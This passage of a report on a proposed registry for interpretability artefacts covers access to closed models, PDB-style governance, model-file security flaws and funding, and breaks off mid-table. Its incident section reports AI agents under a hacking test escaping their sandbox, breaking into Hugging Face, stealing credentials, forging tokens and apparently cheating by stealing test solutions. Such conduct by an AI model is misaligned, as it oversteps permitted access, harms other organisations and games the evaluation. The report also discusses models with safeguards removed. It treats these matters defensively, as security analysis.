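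*Structured access* (2022) proposed an arrangement like this for closed models. An outside researcher would upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. The paper also suggested a central platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which functions. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager called for research APIs that show more of a model's internals than commercial ones do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight partly to meet that need.

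With such an API, an outsider could suppress the Texas latents and see whether the answer changed. They would have to trust that the server was running the right model, but they could compare its ordinary answers with those of the public product. An intervention graph is a file, so a registry could store it with the finding, and another researcher with access could then run the same experiment.

### Giving vetted evaluators access

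Developers more often give deeper access to a few trusted organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-release tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and pilot projects with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Each developer still decides what access to allow, and outside evaluators often get only an API. Some companies don't usually say whom they work with. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors.

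Evaluators can check a developer's claims directly, but everyone else has to rely on their report. Readers therefore need to know what the evaluators were able to do. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose describing this with three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
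|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

They treat the time allowed separately from the access level, because an evaluator with full access for two days may learn less than one with an API for two months. A registry could record the access level, the dates and the evaluator's name with each finding. The level matters because "No hidden goals found" is much weaker evidence at AL1 than at AL3.

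### What the EU can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied isn't enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Providers that refuse access can be fined.

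The article mentions APIs and source code but not weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" while using it. Access may also extend to everything the provider's own employees can see. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but in ordinary English the phrase covers activations, so the Commission could probably require the kind of experiment that NNsight runs.

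The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This addresses the worry that a developer will watch the tests and correct only the answers they cover.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels match the different standards in the Code, though they expect those standards to change.

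None of this gives academics a general right to study closed models. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but they must keep business secrets confidential and use the access for the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Some people who know a closed model best may have trouble qualifying, because they learned about it by working for its developer. A registry could list an evaluation's outcome if the Commission published it, but the registry's operators shouldn't expect to receive the graphs or activations.

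### Releasing a model after it retires

A developer could also deposit a closed model under a hold, and the registry would release it when the developer retired the model. The PDB's holds last a year at most, but a language model might stay on sale for longer. The developer could also keep postponing retirement, so the agreement would need a final date for release.

If Anthropic deposited Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoders in this way, outsiders could eventually regenerate the published graphs and run every intervention themselves. No other option would allow such thorough checks, but they might come years after the findings had influenced other work, and by then people would be using different models.

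An old model can also remain sensitive, because it may contain methods that the developer still uses in newer models or help people do harm. Public release is irreversible, so a developer might more readily let researchers run a retired model remotely than release its weights. Someone would then have to pay to run the model, at least when researchers requested it.

As a useful first step, developers could publish a SHA-256 hash of each model's weights at launch, which takes almost no effort. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but if the developer releases them later, anyone can confirm that they are the same weights.

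### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

The case for studying open models depends partly on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and mechanisms. Barez and colleagues count it among the field's core hypotheses. If it were true in detail, outsiders could learn a lot about closed models without access to them.

So far there is better evidence that methods carry over between open and closed models than that particular findings do. Attribution graphs and NLAs work on Claude and on several open models. Anthropic and Neuronpedia have demonstrated "activation capping" on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which limits how far the model's activations can drift from those of its usual assistant persona. The capped model gives fewer harmful and sycophantic answers. Visitors to the demonstration can try to break it, and Chanin and colleagues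 expect some to succeed. Their attempts may suggest attacks to try on a closed model, but the same limits might affect that model differently.

Findings about planning, for example, may not carry over from small open models to larger ones. Neuronpedia's staff couldn't use Andy Xu's NLA to show a small Qwen model planning a line of poetry. Either the NLA was too weak to detect the plan or the model didn't make one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen-3 models, makes the second explanation more plausible. If it is right, someone who studied only small open models would wrongly conclude that larger language models don't plan either.

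Even a model's base and chat versions can differ too much for SAEs trained on one to work on the other, as Connor Kissane's group found with the first Gemma. A closed model from another company usually differs much more, in size, training text and sometimes architecture.

Replicating a result across several open models makes it more credible, and Zach Goldfine's automated replications could make this routine. However, open models trained on similar web pages aren't independent tests, and his first attempt used only small models. A more informative test would be for a developer to run the same experiment on an open model and on its own closed one, and publish both results. Until someone does, the registry should list an open-model finding as "untested" for Claude or any other closed model.

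### How drug companies share what they learn from private structures

Structural biology has closed collections too. Drug companies have determined thousands of protein structures with potential drugs bound to them, and keep many private to protect their research. Journals can't demand an entry code for a structure that a company never publishes.

The missing structures are especially useful for drug discovery. Only about 10,600 PDB structures contain an approved or investigational drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, a Berlin company. Apheris organised a project in which drug companies trained a shared model on their private structures without pooling the files. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the founding members, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative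 with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

They used federated learning. Each company starts with the same model, trains it on its own structures and sends back only the changed weights. A coordinator combines these into a new model, and the process repeats. In the standard version, the coordinator takes an average weighted by the amount of data each company has. Suppose a company with 6,000 structures moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, and another with 2,000 moves it to 0.48. The new value is (6,000 × 0.56 + 2,000 × 0.48) / 8,000 = 0.54.

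The starting model was OpenFold3, an academic attempt to reproduce Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that some differences from AlphaFold3 remain. The engineers had to adapt OpenFold3 to five separate corporate computer systems before the main training began.

Apheris' *Insights into the unknown* gives the results. The companies trained on 20,167 private structures and tested the model on 1,056 others:

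| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality predictions of where the protein and the drug-like molecule meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Correct positions of the drug-like molecule | 28.9% | 46.8% |

The shared model scored 10 or 11 percentage points higher than the best public model tested. It also did better than any version trained on a single company's data, which gave each company a reason to take part. These are the organiser's own figures, and the test structures came from the same five companies, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The companies own the model's weights, so scientists elsewhere get neither the structures nor the model.

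Closed models also make it hard to tell how much private data helps. Callaway (2026) quotes Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, about a competing protein model from Isomorphic Labs. Corso doubts that proprietary data was essential to the model's reported performance, but he had to infer this from his own team's progress with public data.

The public alternative is much smaller. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the OpenBind project released an open-source model with 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules. That is less than 4% of the number in the private project, but anyone can use these structures to test a model. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are preparing a second private project to predict how tightly a molecule binds.

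AI developers couldn't use the same method to train one SAE for all their closed models. Averaging works for OpenFold3 because every company trains a copy of the same network on the same kind of data. Activations from two language models can differ in length. Gemma 3 27B's contain 5,376 numbers and OLMo 7B's contain 4,096, so their SAEs' matrices have different shapes. Even when the lengths match, the same position usually represents unrelated things in the two models.

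Developers could still run the same experiment on their own models, such as a test of whether each model plans a rhyme in advance, and share only the results. The drug companies received a better model in return for taking part. AI developers would get a comparison with their competitors, which some might prefer not to publish.

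## Security and harmful deposits

People will open files because a registry lists them, whether it stores the files or only links to them. A file may contain hidden code that attacks the computer that opens it. Someone may break into the archive and steal or alter its contents. A deposit may also work as described and help people do harm. A registry needs a separate defence against each of these risks, because a virus scanner doesn't detect whether a working model will be useful to criminals, and a content policy doesn't stop a break-in.

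### Files that run code when opened

To load a model, a program reads a settings file that names the architecture and its parts, builds the model, and fills in the weights. A pickle file can run code when the program loads weights from it. Some models also need their own Python code, which the depositor puts in the same repository. Hugging Face designed its libraries to run this code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

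In June and July 2026, security companies described several ways around this option. Pluto Security found that a malicious entry in the settings file was enough to run code through Hugging Face's Transformers library. The attack worked even against organisations that had followed the recommended precautions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) records a second flaw, which let the settings file for one type of model override the user's choice. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes others in diffusers, a library for image, video and audio generators that has about seven million downloads a month.

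| Flaw | Software affected | Severity (out of 10) | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers before 5.3.0 | 7.8 | A malicious entry in the settings file |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers 5.2.0, LightGlue models | 8.0 | The settings file overruled the user |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 8.8 | The check and the loader disagreed about which files were code |
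| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 7.5 | The repository changed between the check and the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 8.8 | The code came from a second repository or a local folder |

The version range for the first flaw comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). Tarre's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) gives a narrower range, starting at 4.56.0. Interpretability researchers faced the same risk as other Transformers users, because tools such as NNsight load models through Transformers.

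The fourth flaw in the table depended on timing. The library fetched the settings file, checked it, and then fetched everything else in a separate request. If the repository's owner added code between the two requests, the check missed it. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to target a particular user reliably. But the owner of a popular repository could change its contents briefly from time to time and catch some of its users. Requesting a specific commit prevents this because both requests then return the same version. The commit hash that a registry needs for reproducibility is also a security measure, though it doesn't help if that version was already malicious.

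A registry for interpretability artefacts can be stricter than a general model hub. An SAE, a probe or a steering vector is only numbers and a description, so the registry can require safetensors for the numbers and JSON for the description. The June flaws were in settings files, so the registry's software should also reject any field it doesn't recognise. For models that need their own code, the registry could link to the code but never run it automatically. Hugging Face has gone further with its datasets library. According to the programmer Simon Willison, version 4.0.0 removed the trust_remote_code option in July 2025.

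Scanning helps with the files that remain. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier batch of suspicious models on the Hub, about 20% of which opened a connection that could let an attacker into the user's computer. Many may have been tests by security researchers. Scanners mostly find tricks that their developers already know, so a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe.

Attackers can also impersonate a trusted source. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository that stole users' credentials had about 244,000 downloads, according to the security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A registry should confirm who controls an account before showing a company's name beside the account's deposits.

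### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a server used to process uploads. From there, the intruder collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

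Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had done it. The company had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they got out. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

The company followed up on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. They also read some records of search queries. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster.

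Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that its published software was clean. However, OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to the software, though the proposal was closed without taking effect.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, including at weekends. It also brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

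### Protecting an archive that others rely on

Users without their own record of what the public model files should contain had to rely on Hugging Face's statement that the models were unchanged. A registry can supply that record as a list of hashes. A name alone doesn't show that a file is the right one. For example, the OpenAI agents stored their own software on one of OpenAI's internal servers under the name of a trusted package. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but a program requesting the package by name would have received the agents' software, and comparing hashes would have revealed the substitution.

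An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. The registry should therefore attach a digital signature to each record, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The private key has to stay off the public servers. The agents obtained signing keys at both companies and used them to forge access tokens.

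Records and files should be on separate systems with separate passwords, so that breaking into the file store doesn't give an intruder control of the index. Mirrors protect against loss. Ten thousand typical deposits would take up an estimated 20 terabytes, which is small enough for several universities to copy. However, a mirror that copies every change immediately will also copy any damage. Mirrors should therefore keep old versions and check the registry's signature before accepting new ones. Commenting on the break-in, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises backing up model weights as rigorously as databases (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*).

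Automatic quality checks create a risk because the registry has to open strangers' files to recalculate an SAE's scores. It should open them on temporary machines that hold no passwords and can't reach the internet. One of the agents' two routes into Hugging Face used HDF5, a data format in which one file can refer to another. The server followed such a reference and returned its own secrets without running any of the agents' code. A safe format for deposits must therefore exclude both code and references to outside files.

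Converting files for depositors is also risky. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* describes an earlier report by the security company HiddenLayer, which found that attackers could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors, along with the models users submitted. A registry that converts a file should keep the original's hash so that others can repeat the conversion.

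The agents in the break-in found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, so the registry should search each deposit for passwords before releasing it. The agents were also looking for private data, and unpublished deposits on hold or graphs from a closed model could attract intruders too. The registry should encrypt this material and hold as little of it as possible.

### Models without safeguards

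Developers train most chat models to refuse some harmful requests, but other people publish altered versions that rarely refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the Hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and that many were still there in November.

Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", but an altered model may not have been designed for any of those things. In early October the company removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others on the Hub with similar descriptions, including one whose creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware.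 Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one version.

These models could do real damage. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version of the model without its restrictions complied with every harmful request. The security researcher Alan Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but he thinks that offering altered models to everyone makes matters worse. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, replies that the altered model is just "an answering machine" and that its owner may have no bad intentions.

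Deleting a model from one site may only move it to another. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, its users copied those models to the Hub, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports.

### The case for openness

Hugging Face's investigation of the attack is a good argument for open-weight models. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released only in mid-June, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). They ran it on their own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the company.

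Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem it describes is practical, and other defenders could face it. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI* reports that the episode also became part of an American debate about restricting such models. The episode doesn't settle what to do about models without safeguards, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an altered version. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

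Altered models are also useful to security teams, who can test their systems with them, and to interpretability researchers, who can compare them with the originals to study how refusal works. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that openness lets more people examine and prevent possible harms, but concedes that it leaves less control over risks. A registry that refused everything that could be used harmfully would lose much of the material that safety researchers need.

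### Do interpretability artefacts carry a similar risk?

Interpretability research has already contributed to the problem. A 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues helped lay the scientific basis for many of the altered models, and Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about them. The knowledge in the paper mattered more than any file, and controlling deposits would not have stopped it from spreading.

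Most artefacts seem much less dangerous than an altered model. An SAE or an attribution graph can't answer questions, and anyone who can use one on an open-weight model already has the weights and can fine-tune them. An artefact made to weaken a model's safeguards is more worrying, because it may have much the same effect as an altered model in a far smaller file. A probe that a developer uses to detect misuse is another exception, since attackers with a copy could test requests against it until they found some that it missed.

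Natural language autoencoders can partly decode saved activations, so activations from private conversations need the same protection as the conversations themselves. These judgements are based on what each kind of file could be used for, and there is little evidence yet of how people would misuse them.

### Rules for access and review

A registry could publish a record for every deposit and restrict the files only where there is a specific reason:

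| Deposit | Access to the files |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs, labels, graphs and probes | Everyone |
| Activations from private text | Approved researchers, if the people concerned or the law permits it |
| Probes that a developer relies on to detect misuse | Approved researchers |
| Models or artefacts made to weaken safeguards | Approved researchers with a stated project, or nobody |

A person has to check who is requesting access and why before approving it. On the Hub, users can access one of the altered GLM-5.3 models by accepting its conditions, a requirement that would do little to deter a criminal. For the most sensitive deposits, the registry could offer only remote execution. The public record should leave out the address of any unrestricted copy.

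Nobody can review everything on a site the size of the Hub. At their current pace, the PDB's biocurators would need about 150 years to review three million models. A specialised registry would receive far fewer deposits and could release most of them after automatic checks. A person would review deposits that the depositor declares sensitive, that descend from a restricted model or that users report.

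Reviewers should consider what a deposit does as well as how its owner describes it. If a registry removes only models advertised for hacking, uploaders will learn to choose innocuous names. It would be harder to evade a short standard test that gives the deposited model and its parent the same harmful requests and compares the results.

### Withdrawal and disclosure

The public record of a withdrawn file should give the date, the general reason and who made the decision. People who used the file can then tell whether it was withdrawn over a licence dispute, a scientific error or malicious code. If the file was malicious, the registry should also warn everyone it can identify as having downloaded it. Other sites can use the file's hash to recognise exact copies, but not altered ones. Depositors need a way to appeal against a withdrawal, as they have under Hugging Face's policy.

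The registry must never give a withdrawn identifier to anyone else. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation leaves Hugging Face, anyone can register the abandoned name. Software that still requests a model from the old address could then download a stranger's files.

A registry should also date and disclose any corrections to its withdrawal notices. OpenAI and Hugging Face both revised their accounts of the July break-in as they learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such revisions are not a failure as long as the companies date and disclose them.

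Security researchers need a private address for reporting flaws so that they can alert the people who can fix them before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws they found in diffusers on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released a corrected version on 30 April. Public entries for the flaws appeared in May, and the full explanation followed on 27 July, so users had almost three months to update before attackers could read it.

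An interpretability finding can also expose a weakness, such as a situation in which a model's safeguards fail. The researcher could tell the developer and deposit the finding under a hold with a fixed release date. The developer of a closed model can then correct the fault for everyone at once. A long hold would help less with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. In that case, the registry might publish a general warning early and restrict the details.

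## Who would govern, maintain and pay for a registry

A registry needs people to answer security reports, review sensitive deposits and correct records for as long as it exists, but most grants last only a few years. Before choosing a host, the registry's designers should find out who will make decisions, who will pay the staff and what will happen to the records if the host closes.

### A rough budget

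Storage is cheap. Ten thousand typical deposits would take up about 20 terabytes, and storing three copies at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $14,400 a year. Calculating the basic scores for one SAE on a 27-billion-weight model takes about 15 minutes on a GPU, or 75 cents at $3 an hour. Scoring ten thousand SAEs would be a one-time cost of $7,500.

Staff cost far more. Each PDB biocurator handles about 1,000 structures a year, so a registry receiving 1,000 deposits a year would need one curator working at the same pace. Adding two software engineers and a manager, at an assumed $150,000 per person including overheads, brings the total to $600,000 a year. The salaries and the number of deposits are guesses, but halving or doubling them would still leave staff as the main expense.

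Keeping eleven GPUs running all year to offer remote execution of a single 405-billion-weight model would cost about $289,000. A small registry would therefore do better to send users who need remote execution to NDIF.

Four kinds of host could take this on:

| Host | Who decides | Who pays | If the host fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, such as Hugging Face | The owner | Investors and paying customers | Files survive only where someone else has a copy |
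| Small non-profit, such as Neuronpedia | Its own team | Grants and donations | Others can restart it from public code and data, if they find the money |
| Public institute, such as EMBL-EBI | The institute and the governments behind it | Governments and research grants | Another public archive may take over the data |
| Consortium, such as the wwPDB | The members, under a charter | Each member's own funders | Other members already have the data and can carry on |

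### A company: the sale of Hugging Face

Most public interpretability artefacts are already on the Hugging Face Hub, so the simplest plan is to build the registry there. But on 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its reported annual revenue of $150 million (Techzine, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face*). Hugging Face has said it is nearing profitability (Fortune, 2026), which implies that investors have been covering part of the cost of the free service.

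Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the founders refused because the deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted to keep the platform independent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, did not confirm the offer and said that reports about the company's fundraising can be far from reality, but he did say that Hugging Face had rejected many takeover offers before this one. According to Huang, Delangue approached Nvidia about the sale. Anyone who chooses a company for a registry because they trust its founders has to allow for the founders changing their minds.

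Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, support many clouds and types of chip, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. These promises are useful to companies that build or run models, but Huang didn't say in his announcement how long they will last or name anyone outside Nvidia who could enforce them. He also didn't commit to keeping old files, continuing to store them for free or giving notice before deleting them, which are the things an archive's users would care about most.

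Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the Hub popular. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of Nvidia's biggest customers are designing their own chips. If thousands of other organisations run open models, Nvidia has more customers to sell to. This is a good reason for Nvidia to preserve popular models, but a much weaker one for it to preserve an SAE that few people have downloaded.

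Critics worry more about subtle favouritism than about closure. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers library is the gatekeeper for model releases, and that the library's developers will have an incentive to favour Nvidia's chips once Nvidia owns it. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst quoted by Axios, said Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the public does.

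The sale isn't complete. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department was asking in late October whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. These questions were part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Nvidia expected the sale to close in the first half of 2027. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted significant concern from EU regulators as well.

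Nvidia made a similar promise when it bought SchedMD in 2025, saying it would keep access open to the company's open-source software, which schedules work on supercomputers. The Justice Department has reviewed that purchase too, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised the same Reuters report. Competition authorities could make Nvidia's promises about the Hub a binding condition of approval, but they would probably concentrate on the effects on rival chipmakers and model developers, since preserving research files isn't a competition issue.

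A registry can store its files on the Hub while a non-profit owns the registry's index, web address and signing keys, much as the Linux Foundation now owns the safetensors trademark. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post on a company blog, warns that Hugging Face's download library uses the Hub's address by default. Users can change that address with a setting, so a mirror could take over fairly quickly if it already had the files.

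### A small non-profit: Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia belongs to Decode, a project that also includes SAELens. Neuronpedia's donation page, *Decode*, lists Ashgro Inc as the project's host. Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles administration for projects that aren't charities themselves. When Neuronpedia released its code in March 2025, Lin thanked three grant-makers: the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

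All three funders make grants to reduce risks from advanced AI. They understand what Neuronpedia is for, and they can decide much faster than a government agency. But funders with the same goal may lose interest at the same time, for example if they come to see interpretability as a less promising way to make AI safe. Google DeepMind had already made basic SAE research a lower priority by the time it released Gemma Scope 2.

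Neuronpedia's team is small, and Lin explained that its collaborations with researchers didn't scale because they depended on the team's own engineers. The team spent about two months preparing the code for release and put most other major changes on hold during that time. Since the release, outsiders have been able to add features, and anyone can run a private copy of the site with their own models and data.

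Open code and data also make the site easier to replace. If Neuronpedia closed, another group could run the software on its own servers and restore much of the site from the public export. This is better protection than any promise from a company. But somebody would need to have downloaded the export in time, the export doesn't include everything on the site, and the new group would have to pay for the servers.

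A more basic difficulty is that Neuronpedia exists to keep up with new research, while an archive's users want old records to stay readable in the same form. Before the 2025 release, Neuronpedia's database design changed significantly from week to week. Lin promised to be more careful afterwards so that other people's copies would keep working, but he still described rapid adoption of new methods as central to the project. A team with enough people could adopt new methods quickly and also keep old records stable, but a team this small would probably have to neglect one of these jobs.

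### A public institute or national programme

EMBL-EBI belongs to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental organisation with more than two dozen member states. It has run biological databases for decades and doesn't need to make a profit from them. Its pilot archive BioAIrepo shows that it is willing to store AI models, at least for biology. EMBL-EBI would find it harder to justify a general registry of language-model artefacts to the governments that fund it to support the life sciences.

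In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the obvious funder. It supports NDIF with a $9 million grant, so it already treats access to model internals as research infrastructure. But in 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by more than half for the following year. Congress can reject the request, but the possibility of a cut makes it hard for a host to promise staff or depositors anything beyond the current grant.

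Public money can also come with limits on what a registry hosts. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

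Those recommendations are about using the models, not archiving them for research. But a registry with federal funding would hold a lot of Chinese material, including Qwen models, their many descendants and the transcoders made from them. If Congress or an agency extended the restrictions to grant recipients, the host might have to remove files that published papers rely on. The registry could reasonably argue that anyone worried about hidden behaviour in a Chinese model should want more people to examine its internals. Having a second host in another country would be safer still.

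### A consortium: the worldwide Protein Data Bank

The wwPDB combines several hosts in one organisation. *History of Protein Data Bank Japan* (Kurisu, Bekker and Nakagawa, 2022) traces it to a conversation at a crystallography congress in Geneva in 2002. Helen Berman from the US data centre, Janet Thornton from EMBL-EBI and Haruki Nakamura from Osaka University agreed to maintain a single archive, and they announced the consortium in 2003. The BMRB, which archives NMR data, joined in 2006, and the EMDB, which archives electron microscopy maps, joined in 2021, bringing the membership to five.

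The partnership has a charter, which its members have amended repeatedly. They also nominate an advisory committee, which has met every year since 2003. Through it, structural biologists from outside the data centres have influenced the consortium's policies, including the requirement for structure factors.

The members share the work of processing deposits and send the results to one archive keeper, currently the US centre. Every member then distributes identical files. Without a single keeper, two centres could correct the same entry in different ways, and scientists would have to work out which version a paper had used. The members still compete usefully by building their own search and viewing tools for the shared data.

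New members can also start small. Osaka University first ran a mirror of the archive, then sent its lead annotator to the US centre for training. In 2000 it began processing deposits and handled 157, about 5% of the world total. By 2022 its share was 28%, although Kurisu and colleagues describe it as the smallest regional centre in staff and budget. A registry could grow the same way, with universities first copying the files and later helping to review deposits.

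The PDB survived the loss of a host at the end of the 1990s, when it moved from Brookhaven National Laboratory to the group of institutions that runs the US centre today. The Japanese team phased out its mirror of the Brookhaven site and started one of the new site. Scientists kept the archive because another group was ready to take it over and the data were public.

Each member raises its own money. The National Institutes of Health, NSF and the Department of Energy support the US centre. In Japan, Nakamura won a grant in 2001 of 150 million yen a year for five years (about $1.2 million a year at the time). If one country cut its funding, the other members would still have the data, software and trained staff, but they would have more deposits to process and no guarantee that their funders would pay for the extra work.

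### Running costs and replacement value

*A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month* (Iwasa, Goodsell and colleagues, 2025) puts the replacement value of the Protein Data Bank at more than $23 billion, or about $100,000 for each of the more than 230,000 structures it held at the time. This is the cost of repeating the experiments rather than a measure of how useful the results are, and many of the structures would not be worth solving again.

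Kevin Sullivan and colleagues at Rutgers University estimated in 2017 that the US centre cost about $6.9 million a year to run, which is 0.03% of the replacement value. The estimate is old and leaves out the other members, but even ten times as much would be only 0.3%, so funders can easily see why the spending is worthwhile.

The same argument is weaker for a registry of interpretability artefacts. Suppose it holds ten thousand deposits that cost an average of $1,000 each to make. Replacing them would cost $10 million, and a budget of about $620,000 a year is 6% of that, roughly 200 times the PDB's ratio. A funder might reasonably ask whether letting people retrain what they need would be cheaper. Since retraining doesn't recover a lost SAE, the registry should base its case for funding on keeping published claims checkable, not on savings in computing.

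### How PDBWiki's annotations disappeared

Starting in 2007, a separate website called PDBWiki let scientists comment on PDB entries, which the archive itself didn't allow. It had a page for each of more than 50,000 structures. The site went offline in January 2014, leaving a notice that directed visitors to a similar project called Proteopedia, and the contributed comments have been inaccessible since.

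The loss was small, because users had reportedly written only a little over 50 annotations. They disappeared even though keeping a copy would have cost almost nothing, which suggests that preserving such a site's contents has to be somebody's job. The PDB's own entries were unaffected, since paid staff at several institutions looked after them.

PDBWiki also shows that people may contribute very little when a site only allows them to. Neuronpedia's early game attracted far more contributions, but it had leaderboards, collectable items and a shop. A registry that relies on researchers to report wrong labels will need to make reporting very quick, credit the people who do it and pay someone to deal with the reports. It should also regularly send a copy of all comments to another institution.

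### The Model Science proposal

Biecek and colleagues make the most detailed recent proposal for governing a shared repository of findings. They want a new discipline, Model Science, in which researchers would study individual models by verifying whether they work reliably, exploring how they work, steering their behaviour without retraining, and refining the training that shapes them. Each entry in the repository would describe one finding about one model version and link to the material needed to reproduce it.

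They think it may be too early to design the platform in detail, but they set several conditions. No single commercial lab should control it, and contributions should be verified in some way. Contributors need a shared ontology, meaning agreed terms for parts of models and kinds of behaviour, without which nobody can compare their findings. Funding has to last for many years, since the catalogue quickly loses value if nobody curates it. The governing body also has to decide when to delay publishing a finding that exposes a dangerous weakness.

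Existing projects meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
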